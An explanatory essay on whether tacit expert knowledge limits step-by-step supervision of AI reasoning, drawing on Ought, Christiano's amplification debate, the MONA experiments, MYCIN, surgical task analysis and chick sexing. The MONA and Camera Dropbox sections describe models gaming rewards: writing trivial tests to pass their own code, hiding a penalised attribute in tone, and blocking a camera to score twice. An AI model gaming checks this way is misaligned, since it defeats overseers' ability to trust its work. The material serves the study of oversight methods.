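# Tacit expertise as a limit on supervising AI reasoning step by step

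## What step-by-step supervision asks of an expert

Process supervision trains an AI system by giving feedback on the steps of its reasoning, while outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final result. To train a language model to solve algebra problems, a trainer can check its answers against an answer key, which is outcome supervision, or read the working and reward each line that follows soundly from the lines before, which is process supervision. Reading the working requires someone who can tell a good line from a bad one, and many people can do this for school algebra. Researchers also hope to use process supervision for long-range forecasting, policy and scientific research, where the best judges are specialists. Specialists often rely on what philosophers call tacit knowledge, which is knowledge that a person uses in a task but cannot fully put into words. Engineers encountered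 this problem as early as the 1970s, when they tried to build programs from what doctors told them.

### Why supervise steps at all

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun argue for process supervision in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), published by Ought, a research organisation then building an AI research assistant called Elicit. They place machine-learning systems on a spectrum from process to outcome. MuZero, which reached expert play in Go, chess and shogi without human data or hard-coded rules, is near the outcome end. One of its three networks looks like a model of the game, but training adjusts all three together to raise the expected reward, so that network need not represent the game in any form a person could read. At the process end, developers split a task into parts that people understand and supervise each part directly.

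Much of people's confidence already rests on process. Ought's examples include the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because its deployment followed a well-understood plan and its modules were familiar. Ought also cites the dating of the first stone tools. Archaeologists have no known answer to check their dates against, so they infer them from the magnetism of minerals in the surrounding sediment.

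Training AI the same way would let it take on tasks whose outcomes arrive late or never. A forecast of a vaccine's effects over thirty years, for example, provides no outcome to train on until those years have passed. This training would also remove the outcome measure, which a system could otherwise learn to game. Stuhlmüller and Byun expect that capable systems under outcome supervision will eventually find ways to score well that their designers would reject, such as compromising the sensors that report the result. This is called reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing the intended task better.

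The argument that step-by-step supervision reduces gaming is weaker than it looks. When the supervisor's opinion of each step replaces the outcome as the measure, a system can learn to raise that opinion without doing better work, just as it could with an outcome measure. How easily it can do so depends heavily on what the supervisor can see.

Ought works through the example of a person who wants to know whether iron supplements would help or harm them. The person specifies the question (what kind of iron, what benefit, what would settle the decision) and searches for candidate papers. They then check each study. It must address this question or a closely related one, in people similar to the person asking. It must be a randomised controlled trial or a meta-analysis that pools several trials. Its risk of bias must be acceptable, and it must be free of "glaring critiques" and methodological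 limitations. The person discards every study that fails a check and synthesises the rest. If no studies remain, they broaden the question and search again.

Ought calls this "far from a great process", and making it longer would not obviously fix it. Anyone can find out in a minute whether a paper reports a randomised trial, but checking for glaring critiques takes skill that the instruction does not provide. Iron tablets darken the stool, for instance, so participants in a trial may guess whether they are taking iron or a placebo. This matters a good deal if the trial asked people how tired they felt, but hardly at all if it measured iron in their blood. An experienced reader of trials may catch the problem where a novice, following the same instruction in good faith, misses it.

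One could add a line about stool colour to the procedure, and then many more. The question of whether the additions would ever end predates AI.

### Knowing how and saying how

Gilbert Ryle argued in a 1945 paper to the Aristotelian Society that knowing how to do something does not reduce to knowing truths about it. His best-known argument is a regress. If acting intelligently required consulting a rule first, then consulting that rule, which can also be done well or stupidly, would require a further rule, and so on. A reviewer who has a rule about participants guessing their treatment still has to recognize that it applies to a particular trial and decide how much the problem counts against the trial's merits.

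Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, wrote about "tacit knowing" in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) and summed up the idea in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) as "we can know more than we can tell". The standard example is that people can pick out a familiar face among thousands but usually cannot say how they recognize it.

The sociologist Harry Collins pointed out that "tacit" covers quite different kinds of knowledge. Some knowledge, like the point about stool colour, goes unsaid only because nobody has made the effort to say it. A cyclist cannot describe how she balances, although scientists might in principle work it out. A feel for how people use a language belongs to a whole society, and Collins sees no way to spell it out.

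It is hard to know in advance whether a piece of tacit knowledge can be put into words. When the Japanese company Matsushita began developing a home bread machine in 1985, its engineers struggled to mechanise kneading. Ikuko Tanaka, a member of the software team, apprenticed herself to the head baker of an Osaka hotel. After imitating him for a time, she noticed that he twisted the dough as he stretched it. The team needed another year of experiments to build a machine that did the same. Tanaka had described part of the baker's skill, so it had been possible all along to put that part into words.

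Supervision draws on three distinct abilities: *stating* how to do a task, *performing* it, and *recognising* good work from bad on seeing it. People often have one without another. Most people can tell when a dish has too much salt, including people who cannot cook. One example from online debates about AI training concerns an awkward friend who takes slips of paper with clever replies on a date and reads from them. Anyone can see that this is a mistake, but it is much harder to explain why in a way that would also prevent the friend's next mistake of the same sort. Each act of recognition applies only to the case at hand, so a learner has to work out the general pattern from many such judgements.

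### The objection in premises

The worry about process supervision can now go into numbered form.

1. Rewarding a step of reasoning requires a standard for steps.
2. In skilled work, that standard comes from experts.
3. Part of the experts' standard is tacit.
4. Only the part that experts can state reaches the training signal.
5. So training favours steps that are easy to defend over steps that are good.

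The argument needs premise 4 to get from 3 to 5, but premise 4 is false if experts can recognise what they cannot state. An expert can mark a step good or bad without giving a reason. Her marks reflect her tacit knowledge, and a model trained on enough of them may learn a pattern that nobody has ever written down.

Relying on recognition has limits. Premise 4 applies again wherever the expert must mark according to written guidelines or justify each mark to someone else. Recognition also depends on what the expert is shown. A person may recognise a good translation on reading it but have no opinion about a three-word fragment. And training leads a system to produce whatever steps raise its marks, so an expert who reliably recognises good work by colleagues may do worse with work that training has shaped to earn her approval.

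One could also challenge Premise 2, since a trainer might get step labels from a computer. But the common methods look at which steps tend to lead to correct answers, so they don't help on a task with no known answer.

### Three schemes under one name

People use "process supervision" and "process-based supervision" for at least three arrangements. Each requires something different from an expert, so how much of this applies depends on the arrangement.

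**Readable task decomposition** was Ought's approach. Ought described the "fundamental problem" as reducing long tasks to short ones that are meaningful on their own, so that people can demonstrate and grade the short ones. The designer can split the task in advance, or the system can split it while working, since splitting a task is itself a task. Either way, somebody has to state how the work divides, and this is where the objection from tacit expertise is strongest. Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that the record is discouraging. In both computer vision and language processing, systems trained end to end replaced the early structured systems. We would expect this if the designers could state only part of how people see and read, but growth in data and computing power would also explain it.

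The problem of tacit knowledge had already come up in 2018, over a scheme from Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI. As OpenAI described it, people first demonstrate very small tasks, such as judging whether one line of a log file is suspicious, and an AI system learns to do them. People then break slightly larger tasks into pieces that the system can already solve, and the solutions become training data for the next round. Christiano's *Universality and security amplification* rests on the hope that a large group can answer a big query by breaking it into less complex ones. Small pieces were also meant to improve safety, because the less an overseer reads at one time, the less room there is for a manipulative message.

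*Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), a reply on the same forum, uses a translator as its example. (Corrigibility here means roughly being helpful to users and keeping them in control.) The translator's knowledge is stored in something like the connection weights of a large neural network, and it can be reached only through the kind of input the network learned from, which is whole sentences in context. Breaking the task into smaller pieces makes some of that knowledge unavailable. The reply applies the same argument to understanding what a request means and judging what would help the person who made it. It predicts that an overseer working from such pieces would take ambiguous language literally without noticing the ambiguity.

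Christiano had already granted part of the point, writing that "we will lose certain abilities" and calling the result an "impoverished overseer". He hoped that a system with a sound core could regain those abilities as the scheme scaled up and it became more competent and learned from outside sources. He also thought that misreading a user's wishes was a much milder failure than working against the user. Another participant suggested that AI researchers could train the overseers to spot ambiguity. The reply was that people who handle only tiny inputs, and cannot draw on their native judgement, are "human transistors" carrying out somebody's algorithm. Christiano eventually called the objection "reasonable but not decisive", and people on both sides hoped that Ought would run experiments. The translator case is a problem for recognising good work as much as for stating what makes it good,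 because an expert who sees only fragments can do neither properly.

**Scoring the steps of a reasoning trace** requires less of an expert, because nobody has to say beforehand how the task divides. The trace is the text a language model writes on its way to an answer, and each step is scored by people or by a model trained on their scores. PRM800K, a collection of human scores for mathematical solutions, is a well-known example. The judge sees each step along with everything that led up to it, so the objection depends on whether experts can recognise a good step in unfinished work. The method also relies on the trace accurately recording how the model reached its answer, which is a separate question.

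**Approving a proposed action** requires a supervisor to judge the action but not the reasoning behind it. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described this version, and Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, explained it at length in 2023 after a long exchange with him. The AI system thinks for a while, cut off from the internet and from people, then proposes an action, such as sending a certain email. For a sample of these proposals, a supervisor halts the run and judges how good the action looks before it is carried out. That judgement adjusts only the thinking since the previous action. The supervisor assesses only the email, even if the system spent five hours on thoughts that nobody could follow.

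*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, formalised the idea and tested it. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah also wrote a companion post called *MONA*. In the comments, one of them confirmed to Byrnes that the two ideas were the same.

The mechanism is a change to reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training strengthens the ones that earn reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning picks the action $a_i$ in situation $s_i$ that maximises the reward now plus the expected rewards later:

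$$r(s_i, a_i) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j>i} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\right]$$

where $\gamma$ sets the weight of the future. MONA drops the sum and puts an approval term in its place, so that the system maximises $r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i)$. Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves later prospects. The overseer must make that estimate without seeing what the action led to. Under this rule an action that sets up a later trick gains nothing from the trick, because the later reward never flows back to it.

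In the main experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a Gemini 1.5 Flash model write tests to specify a problem described in ordinary language, and then write code to pass those tests. Another language model rewarded the tests for being valid and correct, but not for covering the problem well. The researchers compared ordinary reinforcement learning with MONA. Both used the same rewards for each step, and the only difference was that MONA did not pass reward from the second step back to the first. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, followed by code that passed them and did little else. Its measured reward rose, but its code did badly on good tests that the researchers had held back. Under MONA, the measured reward was lower and the score on the held-back tests was higher. The setting was artificial in that the researchers had told the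 model to program badly at the start, because it was otherwise too good at the task to show improvement.

In a companion experiment that also bears on step scoring, the model summarised loan applications, with a penalty for mentioning the applicant's nationality, and then decided on each loan from the summary alone. By design, nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the summaries avoided mentioning nationality but still conveyed it through tone. The same finances sounded reassuring for a Welsh applicant and worrying for an English one. A reviewer reading a single summary would have found little to object to, which illustrates premise 5, because the step was bad but easy to defend. The MONA model scored about as well as it could without using nationality.

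In MONA, tacit knowledge enters through the overseer's approval of the AI's actions. Farquhar and colleagues list several ways to construct that approval. In the strictest, the overseer asks whether the action would help with their own way of finishing the task, so they must be able to perform the task themselves. In a looser method, which Farquhar and colleagues expect to be right more often, the overseer simply predicts how useful the action will be, because evaluating a plan is easier than generating and executing one. This method relies on the overseer's ability to recognise a useful action. The overseer doesn't have to give reasons, so tacit judgement can count in full.

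However, an overseer will not approve an action whose merit they cannot see. The stock example is Move 37, which top players at first took for a blunder when the program AlphaGo played it in its second game against the Go grandmaster Lee Sedol. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would find such a move difficult or impossible to learn. They accept this limitation for future systems whose rewards nobody can trust, but advise against using MONA on current systems.

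Byrnes thinks step-by-step supervision would lose far more than a few brilliant moves. Suppose an AI system designing an aeroplane proposes to email the bolt supplier and ask at what temperature the factory tempers its steel. That might be exactly right, but an auditor who has not worked closely on the project cannot know. Because training pushes the system towards whatever scores best, the auditor would have to not only confirm a good proposal but also pick it out from a thousand, or a million, that look much like it. Byrnes doubts that any auditor could do this without redoing much of the project. Proposals to gather information are even harder to audit, since their value depends on what information the system lacks, which it can misreport. He suspects that an advanced system supervised this way might achieve nothing significant. He also says that the argument relies on his own picture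 of how future AI will work and may not apply to language models.

In the discussion under the companion post, one of MONA's authors answered a related worry from another reader by pointing out that the overseer sees the history of the task. The overseer may approve a pointless click on the menu when a system is booking a restaurant table, but is unlikely to repeat the mistake at the next step, so the agent would probably waste some effort and still get the table. This is convincing for restaurant bookings, where any adult can recognise progress, but it does little to resolve the bolts example. Another participant proposed that human raters should mark down a leap they do not understand, even a correct one, in favour of a longer chain of steps that each make sense. That proposal turns the objection's conclusion into a deliberate policy, accepting lost capability in exchange for oversight.

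Nobody has yet measured that loss well. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tests it in a toy world from the original MONA paper, a small grid where a program should push one box into a hole but can block a camera and score twice. In the original data, ordinary reinforcement learning cheated 91.5% of the time, while MONA with perfect approval never cheated and did the intended thing 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the perfect approval with classifiers that had to learn what to approve of, which is closer to a real overseer. The best of these runs also showed no cheating, but the program did the intended thing only 11.9% of the time. That run had 1,536 training steps, against about a million in the original experiments, and Heath attributes the shortfall to too little training.

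## MYCIN and the reasoning its physicians left out

MYCIN was a program that advised doctors on which antibiotics to give for serious infections. Researchers at Stanford built it with physicians during the 1970s, and it became one of the best-known expert systems, which are programs that reason with rules obtained from human specialists. A severe infection often needs treatment before the laboratory has identified the organism, so the doctor must choose drugs that cover both the likely causes and the most dangerous ones. MYCIN could consider 120 organisms, using about 450 rules and tables of about a thousand more facts. Each rule was a reasoning step that someone had managed to put into words, so MYCIN is an early example of how much a program can do with such steps and what they leave out.

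### How the rules worked

Each rule joined some findings to a conclusion in if-then form, with a number called a certainty factor for the strength of the link. To get the number, the team asked a physician how much more strongly they believed the conclusion once they knew the findings. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the last chapter of the book that Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe edited about the project in 1984, gives an approximate formula:

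$$CF \approx \frac{P(h \mid e) - P(h)}{1 - P(h)}$$

Here $P(h)$ is the physician's belief in the conclusion before learning the findings, and $P(h \mid e)$ is the belief afterward. A rise from 20% to 52% covers 0.4 of the distance to certainty, so the factor is 0.4. A second rule for the same conclusion covered its own fraction of the distance that remained, so two rules of 0.1 each gave $0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.19$. MYCIN dropped any conclusion with a factor of 0.2 or less, so those two rules together would not put an organism on its list.

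These numbers reflected both belief in a conclusion and how dangerous it would be to miss the organism. The team would have liked separate figures for probability and danger, but the specialists were unwilling or unable to be that precise. The people writing rules also sometimes picked a number with the 0.2 threshold in mind. Little of this seems to have hurt the advice, which needed only four or five levels of strength rather than exact values.

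MYCIN worked backwards from the question it had to answer. To identify the organism, it gathered the rules with conclusions about organisms and tried to establish each rule's conditions by using other rules or asking the doctor at the keyboard. A doctor who wanted to know the point of a question could type WHY, and MYCIN would display the rule it was using. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, another chapter of the book, this began as a debugging aid. Shortliffe had added a command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP, and the team realised that an English version might help physicians. Randall Davis later expanded the command so that a user could repeat it to move up the chain of goals.

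Rule 543, which Clancey (1981), in *The Epistemology of A Rule-Based Expert System*, gives with all its numbers, concerns steroids and meningitis. It has four conditions:

1. The infection that needs treating is meningitis.
2. The evidence in this case is only circumstantial.
3. The infection is bacterial.
4. The patient is taking corticosteroids.

If all four hold, the rule gives *E. coli* a certainty factor of 0.4, *Klebsiella pneumoniae* 0.2 and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* 0.1.

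In one consultation, MYCIN asked whether the patient was a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences against infection. The doctor typed WHY, and MYCIN displayed a rule that a patient who is not a compromised host is not immunosuppressed. A second WHY brought up a rule that a patient who is not immunosuppressed has not received corticosteroids, and a third brought up Rule 543. The doctor could now see how MYCIN would use the answer, but nothing on the screen explained what steroids had to do with those three bacteria. Steroids weaken the immune response, which can let bacteria that normally live in the body cause an infection. Nobody had put that explanation into the program, so typing WHY again could not bring it up.

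### What teaching from the rules revealed

William Clancey joined the project in 1975 and built GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to tutor medical students. The rules proved inadequate for teaching, although the team had assumed that knowledge good enough for giving advice would suffice. Clancey (1983) examined the rules to find out why in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*.

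In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalled that one of MYCIN's simplest rules had puzzled him from the start: if the patient is under eight, don't prescribe tetracycline. He knew what all the words meant but couldn't see why the rule was correct. The reason is that tetracycline binds to growing bone and permanently discolours the teeth, and people don't want black teeth. A prescriber can follow the rule without knowing this, but one who knows it can also see when to break the rule, since a potentially fatal infection is worse than stained teeth.

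According to *Additional Knowledge Structures*, another chapter of the book, MYCIN's builders knew that many rules jumped from A to E, and they deliberately left out B, C and D when these would not improve the treatment or make the rules clearer to clinicians. Doctors on the ward similarly give a diuretic for heart failure without thinking about how it works, and consider the mechanism only if the patient doesn't respond.

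Not all of the missing reasoning was left out by choice. Clancey and his colleagues reported that physicians asked to justify rules they believed and followed "very often can't explain why the rules are correct". Others answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they had consciously taken. These observations came from working with the physicians, not from a controlled study, and some physicians explained their rules well when questioned. One rule was a complicated table of protein levels in spinal fluid, with several certainty factors for each range. An expert reduced it to two thresholds, below 40 for viral infections and above 100 for the other kinds, and then to a contrast between acute and long-term disease. Finally, the expert reduced it to the principle that infection in the membranes around the brain stimulates protein production.

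The rules also contained an unstated plan. In a rule linking alcoholism to meningitis, the condition that the patient is over 17 comes before the condition about drinking, so the program does not ask about a small child's alcohol habits. MYCIN stored the order of the two conditions but not the reason for it. In Rule 543, only the steroids are evidence for particular bacteria, while the other three conditions control when the rule is applied. Because the rule writers put "meningitis" before "bacterial" in rule after rule, the program moved sensibly from infection to meningitis to bacterial meningitis to particular bacteria. Yet it had no record of this plan, and it tried the rules for any one goal in the order in which people had entered them. A student watching the questions could not have told which parts of the sequence had a medical reason.

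Clancey sorted the missing material into three kinds of knowledge. *Strategic* knowledge is a plan for deciding what to consider next, such as looking at common causes of a disease before unusual ones. *Structural* knowledge is the set of categories that lets a general plan apply to a particular subject. For instance, *E. coli* is an unusual cause of bacterial meningitis, and taking steroids is one way to become a compromised host. *Support* knowledge is the reason a rule holds, such as the effect of steroids on immunity.

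A successor program, NEOMYCIN, made the strategy and the structure explicit. Its strategic rules did not mention any disease. One was to pursue unusual causes if there were any, and the program looked up those causes in a separate hierarchy of diseases. MYCIN had nowhere recorded that *E. coli* is a bacterium. Clancey also described a small program that linked MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis to the stages of an infection. This program could explain, for example, that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs.

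Untangling the old rules for NEOMYCIN took many hours with the people who had written them. The work succeeded, which suggests that much of the missing strategy could be stated but had not been recorded. Clancey later recognised a drawback to spelling things out. Doctors often ask a general question before a specific one. If a program replaces that habit with the exact conditions that justify it, such as being in a hurry and looking for a rare finding, it must check those conditions every time and will not use the habit in other situations where it might have helped.

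### The same rules against the specialists

The meningitis rules that Clancey studied came mainly from Victor Yu and Lawrence Fagan, and did very well in a blinded trial. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) describes the trial. A physician unfamiliar with the program's methods picked ten difficult and varied cases of meningitis from a county hospital's records. MYCIN and eight people at Stanford (five faculty specialists, a research fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student) each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The people could take as long as they liked and consult any book. The treatment each patient had actually received made a tenth set of prescriptions.

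Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, then rated the prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that a computer had taken part. They counted a prescription as acceptable if it matched their own choice or was a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (of 80) | Cases acceptable to most raters (of 10) | Cases where treatment missed a treatable organism |
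|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists | 42.5–62.5% (mean 55.5%) | 3–5 | 0–1 |
| Infectious disease fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

The result supports the claim that MYCIN's prescriptions were about as good as those of Stanford's specialists. It doesn't show that MYCIN was better, because its lead over the best faculty member was only two ratings out of 80 and the sample was only ten cases. Yu and colleagues credit the detailed, up-to-date rules and the program's thoroughness, since it never left out a rare disease once someone had entered it.

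So a set of rules can perform as well as experts while leaving out most of the reasons behind the rules. MYCIN chose good drugs in these cases without those reasons, but they would have mattered in more unusual cases. Clancey mentions a fungal meningitis that people normally caught by visiting the San Joaquin Valley. One year it appeared in the San Francisco Bay Area because freak winds had carried the organisms there. A physician who understood how the disease spreads could make sense of this, but a program with only a rule about travel could not.

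In the trial, experts also judged work without stating a standard. The raters saw only prescriptions, not MYCIN's reasoning, so they were judging outcomes rather than process. Their judgements often conflicted. In one case of meningococcal meningitis, MYCIN and four of the raters prescribed penicillin alone. The other four raters wanted to add a second drug and marked penicillin alone unacceptable. Anyone training a system on such ratings would have had to decide whose to use.

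### The bottleneck and its cause

By the time the MYCIN team wrote up its conclusions, getting knowledge out of experts had become the "critical bottleneck" in building expert systems, according to *Major Lessons from This Work*. Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, popularized the phrase "knowledge acquisition bottleneck." People agreed that the bottleneck existed but disagreed about its cause.

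Knowledge engineers, who interviewed experts and turned their answers into rules, saw the problem as a shortage of good methods. In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, Feigenbaum (1977) wrote that much expert knowledge is private because experts are unable, not unwilling, to share it. But he thought a second person could uncover it through painstaking analysis if the expert worked on many specific problems. His evidence was PUFF, a program for interpreting lung function tests. Engineers used 100 cases to draw 55 rules, none of them found in textbooks, out of a lung specialist. Testing exposed gaps and wrong diagnoses, which sometimes surprised and sometimes frustrated the specialist. The work took under 50 hours of the specialist's time. On 150 new cases, the program agreed with the specialist roughly 90 to 100% of the time, depending on the disease and how strictly a match was defined.

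The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart thought the engineers were looking for rules that weren't there. *From Socrates to Expert Systems*, their 1986 essay, later revised, compares the engineers to Socrates, who asked the prophet Euthyphro for the rule by which he recognised piety and got only examples. Plato thought experts had once known the principles and forgotten them. Feigenbaum thought the rules had become automatic, as they do when people learn to tie their shoes. The Dreyfuses thought instead that, with enough experience, rules give way to a direct sense of what each situation calls for. A learner driver changes gear at a speed the instructor names, and later by the sound of the engine, which words cannot properly describe. Feigenbaum had complained that experts kept telling him the rules he suggested failed once you had seen enough cases, so that knowledge "threatens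 to become ten thousand special cases". The Dreyfuses took this as an accurate description of expertise.

The Dreyfuses also argued that if experts really did follow rules, a computer running the same rules faster and without slips should beat them, yet it never rivalled them. The 1979 trial contradicts this for at least one task, choosing drugs from a written summary, although someone had already examined the patient and decided what to write down. In ordinary use, too, the doctor had to tell MYCIN whether the patient was getting better or worse, just as they had to enter a blood sugar level. *Additional Knowledge Structures* notes that the team could have written rules for this from temperature, appetite and colouring, but left it to the physician. The Dreyfuses considered this sort of judgement the hardest to reduce to rules, and MYCIN's good scores don't show whether rules could have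 made it.

PUFF also doesn't establish how experts reason, because its 55 rules could reproduce a specialist's conclusions even if the specialist had never used any of them. Conversely, a failed attempt to extract rules may only mean that the interviewer asked poor questions. Psychologists developed the structured interviews of cognitive task analysis for this reason. Other researchers skipped interviews and had programs infer rules from experts' decisions.

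The Dreyfuses were probably right that experts do not normally consult rules, but Feigenbaum was right that rules can capture a useful part of what experts do, at least on narrow problems. Both accounts support showing cases to experts who supervise an AI system. The MYCIN team found that experts criticised the rules more easily when looking at a specific case than in the abstract. An expert looking at a case can also object to a bad conclusion before anyone has written the rule that would have prevented it.

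### Why MYCIN never reached the wards

MYCIN's history suggests that expert systems later declined mostly for reasons other than the one the Dreyfuses gave. The team stopped developing its medical knowledge in 1978, and no hospital ever used it routinely. Its main problems would have remained even if the physicians had been able to explain everything they knew. The computers that could run it were too expensive. A consultation meant typing answers to 50 or 60 questions, and doctors could not volunteer what they thought important. The program covered only a few kinds of infection, and the project had lost its medical funding. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, also from the 1984 book, adds that most physicians seemed satisfied with the way they already chose antibiotics.

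Maintenance is a more mixed case. A physician new to the project would have struggled to change the spinal-fluid table without knowing why its numbers were there. But Clancey compares this to modifying any badly documented program, and the people who wrote the rules were able to help explain them. Maintenance could also be a burden because the subject itself changed. Digital Equipment Corporation, which used an expert system to configure customers' computer orders, had to keep rewriting the rules as it brought out new machines. Inflated hopes did damage too. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, blamed them partly on the flamboyant names "artificial intelligence" and "expert systems", and compared the hopes with what projects had achieved.

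### Justifications written after the fact

Clancey first thought a rule's justification was an objective record of why the rule was correct, which the experts had and the program lacked. By 1993 he had abandoned this view and called a justification a "design rationale", an account that people put together when they build or revise a model, ideally including what was wrong with the previous version. He wrote that any number of rationalisations for or against a rule are possible as circumstances change. He also rejected the idea that knowledge engineers are like priests who receive the word from experts and pass it down unaltered. The team had helped to create new medical concepts and models by writing the rules. He had once labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", but decided that a better label would have been "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know".

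If Clancey is right, a trainer who rewards a good justification should not assume that doing so also rewards the reasoning behind the decision. In his earlier analysis, he noted that medical students had long learned that bacteria "eat" glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid suggests bacterial meningitis. Research later discredited the explanation, but the sign was still useful. A grader who believed the explanation would have rewarded a false step, and one who knew it was false might have marked down a student who had reached the right diagnosis. Similarly, a physician who immediately refuses to give a child tetracycline but struggles to say why could score worse than someone who has memorised the chemistry.

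Justifications still matter. In Clancey's account, doctors use causal stories mainly to make sense of an odd finding or to check a diagnosis they have already reached. A trainer could likewise treat justification as a separate task with its own test. For the tetracycline rule, the test might be a child whose infection is likely to be fatal without the drug. A system that has only learned to recite what tetracycline does to teeth may still rule it out.

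## What surgeons and chick sexers omit when they explain

The physicians who worked on MYCIN left out many of the reasons behind their rules, but nobody counted how many. Researchers in surgical education have tried to count what surgeons leave out, because trainees learn operations largely from what experienced surgeons tell them.

### Counting the missing steps

In 2010, researchers at the University of Southern California filmed three expert surgeons teaching a cricothyrotomy. This is an emergency operation in which the surgeon cuts through the front of the neck to open an airway. The researchers transcribed the lessons and compared them with a full list of what the procedure involves, which had 46 items. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) gives the averages:

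| Kind of item | Number on the full list | Number the surgeons left out |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 10 (71%) |
| Actions | 27 | 14 (51%) |
| Decisions | 5 | 3.6 (73%) |

The surgeons explained *how* to do only 3.6 of the 27 actions. A trainee who watches the operation can at least see the actions a surgeon does not mention. Decisions are harder to learn by watching, because the trainee cannot see a surgeon consider an alternative and reject it.

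The full list came from cognitive task analysis, a family of methods for finding out what skilled people know and think about as they work. The details vary, but a typical analysis in surgery goes like this:

1. The analyst reads whatever documents exist and watches people do the task.
2. An expert describes the procedure from beginning to end without prompting.
3. The analyst goes back through the description step by step and asks what is missing, what good and bad performance look like, what errors the expert has made or seen, and what skill each step needs.
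4. The analyst repeats the interview with other experts and merges their accounts.
5. Experts review the merged list and settle their disagreements, sometimes over several rounds of written comments.

Analysts may also ask experts to think aloud during the task or to talk through a past case that went wrong. According to the *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools* (2026), guidance from two surgical societies, an analysis typically needs more than 15 experts and takes roughly three to six months.

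The three surgeons in the film also sat for these interviews. They mentioned 20 of the 46 items on average before any prompting, and prompting raised the average to 31. So the average surgeon could describe at least 11 items that they hadn't mentioned unprompted, but still left out about a third of the list.

These figures are weaker evidence about tacit knowledge than they seem. Every item was on the list because some surgeon had stated it, so the study measured how much one surgeon leaves out of what surgeons can state between them. It could not detect anything that none of them could state. The researchers attribute the omissions to automation, in which a surgeon with years of practice performs a step without attending to it. That is plausible, but a surgeon may also skip an item because it seems too obvious to mention, or because she does that part of the operation differently. The exact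 percentages also deserve little weight, because the study covered only three surgeons and five decisions.

*Critical design choices in healthcare simulation education* similarly estimates that clinical teachers can recall about 30% of their automated decisions, and adds that they may fill the gaps with faulty assumptions. For anyone who wants to train a system on expert explanations, these assumptions are worse than omissions because an invented step looks like all the others, while a missing one may be noticeable.

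### Teaching from the fuller list

Trainees generally do better when they are taught from the full list, which suggests that the missing items matter. Clark (2014), in *Cognitive task analysis for expert-based instruction in healthcare*, reports an average learning gain of 45% over instruction based on the usual ways of analysing a task. Clark has long promoted the method, so independent reviews are useful. *Cognitive task analysis-based training in surgery*, a meta-analysis of surgical courses, includes five studies that tested trainees' knowledge of a procedure without a control group. All five found a significant improvement, but almost any competent course would produce one. A study of hip replacement is more informative because it measured performance. According to *Cognitive training for the prevention of skill decay*, this kind of training shortened the procedure, reduced errors and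 helped trainees set the artificial socket at a more accurate angle.

These comparisons are also hard to interpret because people who do a cognitive task analysis usually design a better course too, and either could account for the gain. *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts* tried to separate the two by analysing the teaching materials from both arms of one experiment. The more specific content explained significantly more of the difference than the choices about how to present it. This is only one experiment, but it suggests that including the omitted items contributed to the gain.

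A developer who wrote grading guidelines from one surgeon's lesson would therefore leave out most of the decisions, and a grader who followed the guidelines strictly would give no credit for making those decisions well. But many of these omissions come from how the developer asked, and better interviews would recover some of them.

### A one-minute rule for sexing chicks

Surgeons know that they have more to say. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that professional chick sexers, in contrast, claim that in many cases they have no idea how they decide. They look at the rear end of a day-old chick and simply see whether it is male or female. This has made them a stock example of people with a skill they can't put into words.

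Egg producers need to remove male chicks before paying to feed them, but visible differences, such as the rooster's comb, take about a month to appear. A chick sexer gently squeezes open the chick's vent and examines a pinhead-sized bump, called the bead, for about half a second. A professional can sort 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy.

The psychologist Irving Biederman had tried on and off for almost two decades, without success, to work out from a published set of photographs how male and female chicks differ. Then a newspaper profile led him to Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years. *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (1987) recounts how Biederman and Shiffrar watched Carlson work and asked him to circle the important part of each photograph. Once they knew where to look, they could see a simple difference in shape. The male's genital bead bulges outwards, while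 the female's is flat or hollow. They sketched the two shapes, and Carlson agreed that this difference distinguished the sexes.

To test the rule, they asked 36 students and academics who had never sexed a chick to judge 18 of the photographs, nine of each sex. One group then spent about a minute reading a sheet that explained where to find the bead and compared the male shape to a ball or a watermelon. Everyone then judged the same photographs again in a different order, and five professionals judged them too.

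| Group | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Novices who read the sheet | 60.5% | 84% |
| Novices who did not | 59.0% | 54.1% |
| Professionals | 72% | – |

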